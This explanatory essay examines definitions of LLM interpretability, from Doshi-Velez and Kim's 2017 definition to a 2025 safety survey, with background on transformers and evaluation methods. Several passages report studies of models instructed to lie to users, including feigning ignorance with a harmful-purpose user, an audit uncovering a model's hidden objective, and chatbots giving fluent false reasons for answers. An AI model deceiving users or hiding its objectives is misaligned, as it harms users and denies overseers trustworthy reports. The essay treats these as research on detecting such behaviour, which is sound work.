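# Defining the interpretation of language models: recognising and explaining behaviour in human-understandable terms

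## The definition and the background it needs

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. They answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks, but the companies that build them often cannot say why a model gave one answer rather than another. Interpretation is the research that tries to find out. *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a survey by Lee, Cho and colleagues at Georgia Tech that appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, defines it as "recognizing and explaining LLM behaviors in human-understandable terms". The survey excludes "methods requiring major architectural changes, as they hinder practical integration". A model's architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections through which it computes, so this rules out methods that require a developer to build a substantially different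 model so that people can understand it better.

Lee and colleagues used both sentences to choose papers. They looked for work that connects interpretation with safety, and chose nearly 70 papers about four kinds of unsafe output: hallucination (false statements in confident prose), jailbreaks and harmfulness (dangerous or abusive output, often in response to a prompt that gets round the model's safety training), bias, and privacy leakage (private details memorised from the training text). They left out general performance problems, and included unsafe outputs whether or not the user meant harm. They covered only autoregressive transformers, the family of models behind today's chat assistants.

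Lee and colleagues use the definition to choose papers, so it doesn't need exact boundaries, and it would be unfair to judge it as a finished theory. They call it "established" and cite four earlier works for it, the oldest by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim from 2017. "Established" seems too strong, because near the end of the same survey they write that the field has no clear consensus on what "interpretability" or "faithfulness" means (an explanation is faithful when it matches how the model produced its output). Their own wording also changed, from "extracting knowledge from an LLM" in the preprint to "recognizing" in the published version.

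### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Breeden (2026), in *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "unhappiness", which a model might split into "un", "happi" and "ness"; a vocabulary of about 50,000 such pieces can spell nearly anything. Each token has its own list of numbers, and tokens that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists.

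These starting lists ignore context. The word "bank" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about deposits as in a sentence about a river. The model then passes the lists through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every token's list based on the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. By the upper layers, the two uses of "bank" have quite different hidden states.

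Most of the mixing between tokens happens through a weighted average. For the token in position $i$, the layer computes

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the list of numbers that token $j$ contributes, and $s_{ij}$ is a score for how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. The second formula, called softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Jiang (2026), in *Introduction to Large Language Models*, works through a toy case with lists of two numbers. For the word "sat" in "the cat sat", suppose the scores for the three words are 1, 0 and 1. Softmax turns them into shares of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. If the words contribute the lists [2, 0], [0, 2] and [1, 1], the new list for "sat" is about [1.26, 0.74]. A real model uses lists thousands of numbers long, computes many such averages side by side,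 puts each result through a small network, and repeats the procedure at the next layer.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. In Jiang's illustration, the model is given "The cat sat on the" and assigns a probability of 0.41 to "mat", 0.19 to "floor" and 0.11 to "sofa", with the rest spread over the other tokens. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so even a whole essay is generated one token at a time. This process is called autoregressive generation.

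The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine all these calculations. Engineers choose the architecture, but training sets the weights. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the weights start out random, the model guesses the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely, over trillions of repetitions. A shorter second stage teaches the model to follow instructions. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, described the process as "sort of growing" the model.

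Language model architectures change. In an ordinary transformer, each token goes through the layers once before the model produces the next token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that OpenAI designed part of Astra to pass tokens through the same block of layers several times, in order to save computing power. Several safety researchers disliked this design because the model does some of its reasoning in the repeated passes, which leave no text that a person could read.

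### Why reading the weights does not explain an answer

The model gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, has 116.83 billion weights by OpenAI's count, and each token's hidden state holds 2,880 numbers. According to SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026), a model with 200 billion weights, printed in 14-point type, would cover about 46 square miles, roughly the area of San Francisco.

Size is only part of what makes a model hard to understand. A person with enough patience could do the arithmetic by hand, arrive at "mat", and still be unable to explain why the answer was "mat". The toy list [1.26, 0.74] has the same problem. Every step that produced it is visible, but neither number is labelled with a meaning such as "the subject is an animal". Quanta Magazine compares researchers to a neuroscientist with a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron. The researchers have all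 the data they could ask for, but still cannot use it to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

Researchers can change the numbers inside a model and observe the effect, which they call an intervention. In one type of intervention, they copy hidden states from the model's processing of one prompt into its processing of another. Researchers have used this method to work out where a model stores certain facts. The results need careful interpretation. A concept may seem to be stored in one part of a model, yet editing another part can change what the model outputs about it. In some experiments, when researchers switched off a component, others took over its function, so the test could make an important component look unimportant.

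All of this requires access to the numbers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as hidden states or token probabilities. White-box access covers the whole model and includes the ability to train it further. Most outside evaluations of AI models rely on black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as publishing the weights of their most advanced models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba as having published weights only for less advanced ones. It lists no published weights for Anthropic.

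Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much a researcher loses by seeing only text. They tested one task, lie detection, on four models with published weights. In each conversation, an instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true, and they trained a small classifier to pick out the lies. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier averaged 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden states. It did slightly better, at 0.92, with only 100 conversations plus the hidden states of the layer nearest the output, and it reached 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and that layer. Further layers added very little on average.

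That is a real advantage, with two limits. The classifier averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie that were absent from its training, even with full access and the most data, so part of what it had learned was probably specific to one experiment. Its score also does not explain why a model lied. Goyal and colleagues also recall an earlier auditing game in which one team uncovered a model's hidden objective and a rival team, working through a text interface, did not. The successful team had the training data as well as the weights, so it is hard to say how much the weights helped.

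### Post-hoc and intrinsic methods

A post-hoc method interprets a model after training, without changing how it computes its answers. One example is a probe, such as the lie detector above, which is a classifier trained to read some property from the model's hidden states. An intrinsic method makes the model compute its answers through interpretable parts built into it. The standard example is the concept bottleneck, a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept, such as "sport". The prediction has to pass through this layer.

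Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, offer a usable test for telling intrinsic methods from post-hoc ones. A method is intrinsic if its interpretable part lies on the path of the computation, so that changing that part changes the output. Removing a probe leaves the model's answers unchanged, whereas changing the "sport" unit in a bottleneck may change them. The intrinsic approach is attractive because an explanation in terms of those units describes something the model really used, while a probe may pick up a property that is present in the hidden states but plays no part in the answer. The traditional objection is that intrinsically interpretable models perform worse. The sentence on "major architectural changes" excludes some intrinsic methods but no post-hoc ones.

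### Four places to look for an interpretation

Lee and colleagues sort the remaining methods into four groups, according to which part of a model's life cycle or operation a researcher examines. The groups differ considerably in the access they require.

| Where researchers look | What they do there | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Estimate how much each training example contributed to an output | The data, and usually the weights |
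| Input tokens | Find out which parts of the prompt the output depended on | Text access for swapping words; the weights for most other techniques |
| Model internals | Probe hidden states, disable or swap components, or translate hidden states into words | The weights, or an interface that exposes internals |
| The model's own explanations | Have the model write out its reasoning, or assess its answer afterwards | Text access |

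Each of the four approaches has weaknesses. Companies mostly keep their training data private. The simplest way of tracing an output to that data is to look for training examples with similar hidden states, but this doesn't show that those examples caused the output. Swapping words in a prompt can produce unnatural text, on which the model may behave unusually. Researchers studying model internals have so far mapped whole chains of components mainly for simple grammar and arithmetic. Lee and colleagues warn that a model's own explanations can be unreliable and need checking.

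The survey defines interpretation broadly enough to include changing words in a prompt or asking a model for its reasons, which anyone with a chat window can do. Axios describes interpretability more narrowly, as looking at the wiring inside a model instead of testing what the model does, and many researchers would use the word that way. Whether asking a model for its reasons counts as interpretation depends on what "explaining" requires.

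### The parts of the definition

One of the situations on which Goyal and colleagues tested their probes shows the difference between recognising behaviour and explaining it. A user states a harmful purpose and asks a question, and the model falsely replies that it does not know the answer.

The *behaviour* could be this one reply, the first token that committed the model to it, or a tendency to feign ignorance with every user who sounds dangerous. An explanation of the single reply may not explain the tendency. *Recognising* the behaviour might mean only flagging the reply as a lie, which a probe can do with fair success, or it might mean identifying something inside the model, such as a pattern in the hidden states that appears whenever a user announces bad intentions. *Explaining* the behaviour takes more than either. A researcher has to say what caused the denial, and an intervention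 that removes the supposed cause should stop the denial.

An explanation in *human-understandable terms* can't be a list of 2,880 numbers. "The model registered a harmful purpose" is much better for an ordinary reader, but an engineer who wants to repair the model may find that sentence too vague and the numbers more useful.

The *exclusion* differs in kind from the other four parts. Suppose a developer rebuilt the model so that every reply had to pass through a unit named "harmful purpose", which anyone could read and switch off. Researchers could then recognise and explain the behaviour in plain words, and nothing in the definition disqualifies such a model. Lee and colleagues would still leave it out for a practical reason, that rebuilt models are hard to put to use. This is a claim about engineering, and it could be true of some designs but not others.

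## Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of 2017

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". The paper is the oldest that Lee and colleagues cite for their definition. It predates chat assistants, and its examples are models that help doctors with patients or decide on loans.

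Doshi-Velez and Kim adapted their definition from Merriam-Webster's entry for *interpret*, which reads "to explain or tell the meaning of : present in understandable terms". They left out "tell the meaning of" and added "ability" and "to a human". The 2019 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* has almost the same definition, but with "to provide the meaning" in place of "to present". Later authors disagreed about whether describing how a model works is the same as conveying what its output means.

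Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Some of the researchers they cite treat an explanation as a logical proof and others as an account of a mechanism. Doshi-Velez and Kim don't choose between them, so their definition rests on a word they leave undefined. They write that most researchers at the time relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They think this has some merit, because humans are the right judges of what humans can understand, but it doesn't help with comparing models. If one model uses only a few features of each case and another compares each case with a few typical examples, nobody can tell just by looking which is more interpretable.

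### Whose ability?

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as an ability but do not say who or what has it. It could be the model. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, reads the definition this way and adds the word "output", so that the ability is the machine learning system's ability to present its output. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, also attributes interpretability to the model, but as a passive characteristic, meaning how much sense the model makes to people. A short formula can have this characteristic without explaining anything, because a person can read it.

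The ability could also belong to a method, such as a post-hoc tool that explains a model too complicated to read, or to the person. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) defines an interpretation as the understanding someone gains about the cause of a decision after receiving an explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim move between these readings. They write about a system that "can explain its reasoning", but they want tests that work equally well whether the explanation is the model itself or a post-hoc account of it. The choice of reading makes little difference for a short formula, but a large one for a chatbot that writes fluent, false reasons for its answers. If the ability belongs to the model, the chatbot seems to have it, even though a person who believes its reasons has gained no understanding.

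### When people need an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim don't think that every system needs to be interpretable. Their argument for when interpretability is needed has four steps:

1. People want more from a system than accurate predictions. They also want it to be safe and fair, for example.
2. Nobody can write some of these goals down completely. No one can list every hidden factor that might make a credit-scoring system discriminate, or every test that a semi-autonomous car ought to pass.
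3. Developers can't fully train a system towards a goal that nobody has fully written down, or fully test it against that goal.
4. An explanation shows a person how the system reached its output. The person can compare this with what they wanted, including the parts they never wrote down, and notice a gap.

They call the problem in the second step *incompleteness*, and they distinguish it from uncertainty, which can be measured. Engineers can calculate how uncertain a tracking system's estimate of a missile's position is and reason with that number. Similarly, statisticians can estimate how much the results of a model trained on little data would vary. Incompleteness, however, produces an error of unknown size. For example, if a bank never thought about some form of discrimination, no margin of error on its model's predictions will include it.

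The second step is convincing, although the list of goals that nobody has formally defined can get shorter. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that researchers found formal definitions of fairness and privacy, and that rigorous work on both then flourished without the need for interpretability.

A medical case supports the fourth step. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia, which predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given patients with asthma less treatment and put them in danger. Testing the model's accuracy on past patients would not reveal the problem, but a doctor who could see how the model used asthma would probably object.

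The argument's weakest point is that the doctor would need a true account of the model. Lipton warns that developers trying to satisfy people's subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading explanations. He compares them with university admissions officers who attribute a decision to an applicant's "leadership" when the real reason is race or gender. Such an explanation would hide the gap, though Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make gaps visible.

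They describe five situations in which incompleteness arises:

- *Scientific understanding.* A scientist wants knowledge, and nobody has a complete way of stating what knowledge is.
- *Safety.* Engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail.
- *Ethics.* A lender may want a fair model but hold an idea of fairness too abstract to put into code, or there may be biases that nobody thought of in advance.
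- *Mismatched objectives.* The system optimises a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might aim to control cholesterol and ignore whether patients are likely to stick to the treatment.
- *Trade-offs.* Two goals compete, such as privacy and accurate prediction, and people have to decide case by case how much of one to give up for the other.

The last situation fits the argument less well than the others, because each goal may be fully specified and people may lack only a rule for weighing one against the other. Explaining a single output won't provide that rule, though it might show what a particular compromise gives up.

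Doshi-Velez and Kim give ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples of systems that need no explanation. They say a system may not need one either because a bad result has no significant consequences, or because people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it even though it is imperfect. Collision avoidance must qualify for the second reason, because its failures can have serious consequences. Neither reason applies to a general-purpose chat assistant, because some of its mistakes matter a great deal and users keep finding new tasks on which nobody has validated it.

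### Three levels of evaluation

Because they could not define explanation, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed ways to test it. They describe three levels of evaluation, which differ in whether people take part and in how realistic the task is. A small invented example shows how the levels work. Suppose a bank gives each loan applicant a score

$$S = 50 - 10L - 0.5D + 2A$$

where $L$ is the number of recent late payments, $D$ is the percentage of available credit that the applicant is using, and $A$ is the average age of the applicant's accounts in years. The bank lends to anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with one late payment, 40% of their credit in use and accounts averaging five years old gets $50 - 10 - 20 + 10 = 30$, so the bank rejects them.

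**Functionally-grounded evaluation** is the least expensive level and involves no people. The developer chooses a measurable property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. Here the developer might count features and report that this model has three while a competitor's has thirty. Doshi-Velez and Kim require that earlier experiments have already shown that people understand this sort of model. Without those experiments, the developer has shown that the model has fewer features but not that people can understand it.

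In **human-grounded evaluation**, researchers run such experiments with real people on simplified tasks. The participants don't have to be experts, so researchers can recruit many of them at low cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tests.

In a *binary forced choice*, volunteers see two explanations and pick the one they think is better. For the rejected applicant, one might be the formula and the other the sentence "You are using too much of your credit." This test measures which explanation people prefer, and they may prefer a simple one that is wrong.

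In *forward simulation*, volunteers get an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output. Given the formula and the applicant's details, they should answer "rejected". That answer is correct even if the applicant would have repaid the loan, because the experiment tests whether volunteers understand the model, not whether the model is right. Doshi-Velez and Kim include a version in which people have to tell a model's true output from a corrupted one. Forward simulation is harder to pass with a false explanation, which will usually lead to wrong predictions eventually. Guessing can still inflate the results. If the bank rejects nine applicants in ten, a volunteer who always answers "rejected" will be right 90% of the time, so the experiment needs a comparison group that gets no explanation.

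In *counterfactual simulation*, volunteers also see the output and must work out what would change it. The applicant needs ten more points to get the loan. Without the late payment, the score would be 40 and the bank would lend. Cutting credit use from 40% to 20% would have the same effect.

A good result on any of these tests is informative about real use only if the simplified task keeps the essential features of the real one. **Application-grounded evaluation** checks this by using real people on real tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a system that has to help lawyers reach decisions in loan discrimination cases. Researchers could give some lawyers the formula, give others an explanation written by a human loan officer, and count how many discriminatory rejections each group identifies. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider human-written explanations an important baseline for such studies. This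 level of evaluation needs no assumption about a proxy or a simplified task, but it takes experts' time, and a result about lawyers and loans may not hold for doctors and diagnoses.

The loan model could easily do well on the other two levels and badly on this one. It has only three features, and volunteers who can do arithmetic will get every forward simulation right. But people who are young or have recently arrived in the country tend to have new accounts, so $A$ may put them at a disadvantage. The formula doesn't show this, so the lawyer could predict every decision the model makes and still not notice any discrimination.

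Some experimental evidence also suggests that a model with a good score on a proxy may not be more useful to people. Broniatowski cites an experiment in which using a model with few features did not make people's predictions more accurate. It may even have made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes, because they had too much information. This is only one experiment, but using few features is among the most common proxies for interpretability.

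Correct counterfactual answers can still create a problem for the bank. Lipton notes that people can lower their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. The rejected applicant could double their limit, bring $D$ down to 20% and get the loan without being any more able to repay it. The explanation would then expose a gap between the bank's score and its real goal, as Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped, but it would expose that gap to applicants as well as to the bank.

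Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed connecting the levels by building a large table, with real tasks in the rows and interpretation methods in the columns, that records how well each method worked on each task. Researchers could then use statistical analysis to look for factors that make tasks alike, which might include whether the user wants to understand a single decision or a general pattern, and how much time the user has. They could test these factors in cheap experiments with volunteers. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that the table would be expensive, because filling in each cell takes a study in a real application.

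### Lipton, Murdoch and NIST

Lipton had looked at the same literature shortly before and concluded that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning". Researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition or the word was ill-defined, and his reading suggested the second.

Lipton separated two ideas that researchers had been combining. Transparency concerns how a model works, while post-hoc explanations give people other useful information about it, such as a written justification or a list of similar cases. The strictest kind of transparency is simulatability, which means a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The loan formula is simulatable, but a linear formula with thousands of features isn't, which is one reason he rejected the common belief that linear models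 are always more interpretable than neural networks.

Simulatability is much more demanding than forward simulation. Nobody could work through a large language model's billions of weights in a reasonable time, but a person with a good explanation might predict how the model will respond to some prompts.

Lipton explains the demand for interpretability much as Doshi-Velez and Kim do, tracing it to a mismatch between what a model is trained to do and what matters when people use it. They disagree mostly about how to define the term. Doshi-Velez and Kim kept one broad definition and proposed several tests, while Lipton wanted anyone making a claim about interpretability to specify a definition first. In a follow-up, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), he criticised both supporters and opponents of interpretable models for not specifying one.

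A later definition, given by Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, puts more weight on accuracy. It describes interpretable machine learning as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into its problem. The definition also makes clear that a researcher does the extracting, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim leave unclear who has the ability to explain.

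Murdoch and colleagues also require descriptive accuracy, the degree to which an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition does not explicitly require this. A false story about the loan model could be understandable, and whether it would count as an explanation depends on the meaning of "explain", which they left undefined.

An earlier preprint by the same group, *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), mentioned only relationships contained in data. Adding those "learned by the model" was important for finding faults, because a model can learn relationships that don't hold in the world. Murdoch and colleagues are careful about causal claims. Their methods might show that heavy credit use is associated with default, but can't establish that it causes default. Why the model rejected someone is a separate question, which a researcher can investigate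 by changing the inputs.

Murdoch and colleagues treat "explainable", "intelligible" and "transparent" machine learning as other names for interpretable machine learning. Broniatowski, in the NIST report, separates interpretability from explainability. He says an explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation conveys what the output means for someone with a decision to make. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. For the rejected loan applicant, the explanation is the formula, the score of 30 and the threshold of 40, and the interpretation is that the applicant looks risky and should pay off some debt.

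This distinction is useful, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's phrase "to explain or to present in understandable terms" is broad enough to cover both parts. US credit rules seem to require some of each. Broniatowski notes that lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a rejection and accurately describe the factors they scored.

Other authors distinguish interpretability from explainability differently, sometimes reversing the two terms. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings, roughly what Broniatowski calls explainability. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), uses the two words for two kinds of system. An interpretable model has a form that people can follow from the start, whereas explaining a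 black box means building a second model to account for the first. She wants developers to stop explaining black boxes when the stakes are high. Readers therefore have to check which meaning an author intends.

### Is the definition circular or too loose?

*Explainable AI*, a review of interpretability methods, lists Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition among the most popular, but criticises all the available definitions for lacking mathematical rigour. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) adopts it as a common definition while adding that researchers don't agree on it.

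Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, object that definitions in this field are circular. They find that most textbook definitions of "interpretation" rely on the word "explanation", and that some definitions of "explanation" rely in turn on "interpretation" or "understanding", which their authors don't define. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability through explanation but don't define explanation, so their definition is not circular by itself. It becomes circular when a reader combines it with a definition of explanation from one of the works that Palacio and colleagues list, which describes an explanation as a collection of features from an "interpretable domain". Palacio and colleagues try to avoid the circularity by defining an explanation as a description of facts that helps a person understand them, and an interpretation as the assignment of meaning to that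 description. Their definition of interpretation thus includes meaning, which Doshi-Velez and Kim had dropped from the dictionary entry.

A more serious complaint is that the definition is too loose. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) describes a recurring illusion that the English meaning of "explanation" will turn smoothly into a technical definition. A developer cannot learn from the phrase "understandable terms to a human" how to build an interpretable model or how to check whether a model is interpretable.

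Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, offer a mathematical replacement. Let $m$ be the model, $h$ the user's own way of reasoning, and $\tau$ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input $x$,

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$$

On the left, the model computes its output and someone translates it into the user's terms. On the right, someone translates the input and the user works out the answer. The user understands the loan model in this sense if both routes lead to "rejected" for every applicant the bank rejects and to "accepted" for every other applicant. The condition amounts to perfect forward simulation on every possible input.

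Nobody could check the equation directly for a model of any substantial size, because even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $10^{30}$. The equation also rules out little, since Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, given the right translation and the right user.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, calls the ability to predict a model's output essential "but not enough" and adds three conditions. Roughly, an interpretable model should discard irrelevant information, use concepts that have the same meaning in the model as they do for the user, and combine them in a way the user can reason about. This definition is much more precise, but it excludes ordinary feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input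 mattered, and sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split hidden states into separate features. Both are common tools for studying language models, so a survey that adopted this definition would have to leave out much of the field.

Doshi-Velez and Kim had a reply to the charge that their definition is loose before most of these critics wrote. They expected evaluation to supply the content that the definition lacks. In *Why Interpretability*, the abstract of a talk on their joint work, Doshi-Velez compares wanting interpretability to wanting "good predictions". That goal is also vague, so researchers choose a specific measure for each purpose, such as average accuracy or the share of true cases that a test detects. On this view, "interpretable" needs no single formal definition, as long as each researcher states what an explanation is for and tests whether it succeeds.

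This is a good answer to the demand for one universal formula, but the comparison makes interpretability seem easier to evaluate than it is. Researchers can usually check a prediction against a known outcome, but they have no record of a model's correct explanation to check against. They also have to run the tests, and a good result on a simpler test may not carry over to real use, as with the lawyer and the loan formula. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) still say that the field mainly lacks evaluation criteria, not new methods. They want researchers to judge interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside interpretability research, which is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding level of evaluation.

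## How the definition was adapted to models that generate text

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability without specifying what an interpretable system explains. This hardly mattered in 2017, because their example systems mostly gave one prediction or decision per case, which left little doubt about what needed explaining. Lee and colleagues specify "LLM behaviors" as the thing to be explained. The three later works they cite for their definition specify it differently.

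In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on deep neural networks, mainly on methods for studying a network's internal parts. They define an interpretability method as any process that characterises an AI system's "computations" in human-understandable terms. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) adapted Murdoch and colleagues' definition to language models, defining interpretation as the extraction of "relevant knowledge from an LLM".

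*A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (Hsieh, Bi and colleagues, 2024) defines interpretability in two ways. In the first chapter, it is the degree to which a human can understand "the cause of a decision". In the fifth, on language models, it is the degree to which a human can understand "the internal workings of the model". The definition of explainability changes in the opposite direction, from a model's "internal mechanics" in the first chapter to the reasons for its predictions in the fifth.

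### The wordings side by side

| Work | Object | Act | Terms | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Not stated | "explain" or "present" | "understandable terms" | "a human" |
| Räuker and colleagues | A system's "computations" | Characterise | "human-understandable terms" | None named |
| Singh and colleagues | Relationships "contained in data or learned by the model" | Extract "relevant knowledge" | Not stated | Whoever has the problem at hand |
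| Hsieh and colleagues, chapter 1 | "the cause of a decision" | Understand | Not stated | "a human" |
| Hsieh and colleagues, chapter 5 | "the internal workings of the model" | Understand | Not stated | "a human" |
| Lee and colleagues, preprint, June 2025 | An LLM's "behaviors" | Extract knowledge in order to explain | "human-understandable terms" | None named |
| Lee and colleagues, published, November 2025 | "LLM behaviors" | Recognise and explain | "human-understandable terms" | None named |

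What counts as interpretation depends on whether the definition refers to a model's computation or its behaviour. Räuker and colleagues describe "frivolous" neurons, which contribute so little that they can be removed without harming the network. A researcher who correctly works out which inputs activate such a neuron has characterised a computation but has not explained anything the model does, so the finding would not satisfy Lee and colleagues' wording. By contrast, removing a word from a prompt and watching the answer change helps explain the answer but reveals nothing about the computation that produced it.

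Singh and colleagues have the widest definition, which covers both interpreting a language model and using one to find patterns in a dataset. If a hospital gave a model its patient records and asked which treatments went with shorter stays, a true answer would count as interpretation, even though the hospital would learn only about its patients, not about the model. That answer would not count under either of Lee and colleagues' wordings.

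The "cause of a decision" is different again, because it can lie outside the model. A model may give a false answer because its training text contained a false sentence, and a person could discover this without understanding any of the model's internal workings.

The two versions of the survey also differ in substance. In the preprint, the knowledge has to come "from an LLM", which fits awkwardly with methods that trace an output to the training data. The published version drops that condition. "Knowledge" also normally implies truth, so a false account of a model would not meet the preprint's definition. In the published version, whether an account must be true depends on how strictly a reader takes "recognizing" and "explaining".

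### Is the definition "established"?

Lee and colleagues call the definition "established" in both versions, but all four works they cite for it contain remarks to the contrary. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that there was "little consensus" on what interpretability is. Räuker and colleagues repeat an earlier complaint that the term "lacks precise meanings when applied to algorithms". Singh and colleagues call interpretability "poorly defined" unless someone specifies the problem and the audience. Hsieh and colleagues write that it has "no universal definition".

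The 2017 remark is weak evidence, since a definition can become established after its authors complain that there isn't one. But Been Kim doesn't seem to think hers did. In lecture slides, Kim (2024) lists it under the heading "In ML (among many)", next to the "cause of a decision" wording that Hsieh and colleagues use. She credits that wording to a 2017 work by Miller.

Lee and colleagues' published wording most closely matches a

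 survey that they don't cite for it, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Zhao, Chen and colleagues define explainability as the ability to "explain or present the behavior of models in human-understandable terms". They credit Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose definition does not mention behaviour, and a 2019 work by Du and others. A similar formula was therefore in use for language models two years earlier, so Lee and colleagues did not invent theirs. Researchers broadly agree that interpretation should leave a person understanding something about a model, but they have not settled whether that something is a decision, a computation, a learned relationship or a behaviour.

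### What is different about a model that writes

Zhao and colleagues divide language models by how people use them. Developers used to take a medium-sized model, usually with up to a billion weights, and train it further for a single task, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. With newer, larger models, users type a prompt and get text back.

A classifier chooses its label from a short list known in advance. If a bank's model can only accept or reject applicants, asking why it rejected someone means asking why it didn't accept them. A model that generates text has far more possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible strings of ten tokens, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, there are still too many sensible replies to list. Anyone who asks why a model wrote a particular sentence therefore has to decide what they expected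 it to write instead, and different choices lead to different explanations.

Some older methods require a lot of computation on large models. One of the best known, SHAP, treats the parts of an input as players in a game and divides the credit for the output among them. Doing this exactly requires testing the model on every combination of parts. The three-feature loan formula has $2^3 = 8$ combinations, but a twenty-word prompt has $2^{20}$, just over a million, and each requires another run of a model with billions of weights. Researchers use approximations instead, but Zhao and colleagues still consider such techniques less practical for the largest models.

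Defining interpretation as explaining behaviour also lets researchers who have only a text interface interpret a model, by changing prompts and comparing replies. They could do very little interpretation if the word meant characterising computations.

A language model can also answer questions about itself, which a loan formula can't. For example, Singh and colleagues note that a user can ask "Why didn't you answer with (A)?" and get an immediate response. They cite interviews in which doctors, policymakers and other decision-makers strongly preferred conversational explanations. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) collected over 14,000 papers and used a language model to pick out about 2,000 on the interpretability of models that process language. Since the arrival of LLMs, nearly half of the papers from outside language-processing research have used explanations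 in ordinary language.

A model's answer to "Why didn't you answer with (A)?" is also generated text, so it is another behaviour of the model. The answer may be false, and someone may need to explain why the model wrote it, a complication that did not exist in 2017.

### Definitions in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys of language models use different wordings of the definition. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines explainability as the ability to make "a model's internal logic and outputs understandable to humans". This definition covers both computations and behaviour, but leaves unclear whether a method must clarify both.

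In their 2025 survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni find no universal consensus on exact definitions of interpretability and explainability, although they think researchers share a "fuzzy notion" of what the words mean. They call a model interpretable if people can see the link between its inputs and outputs or follow its mechanism. They call it explainable if the model, or a simpler stand-in for it, can explicitly describe what informed a decision. Despite this distinction, they use the two terms interchangeably.

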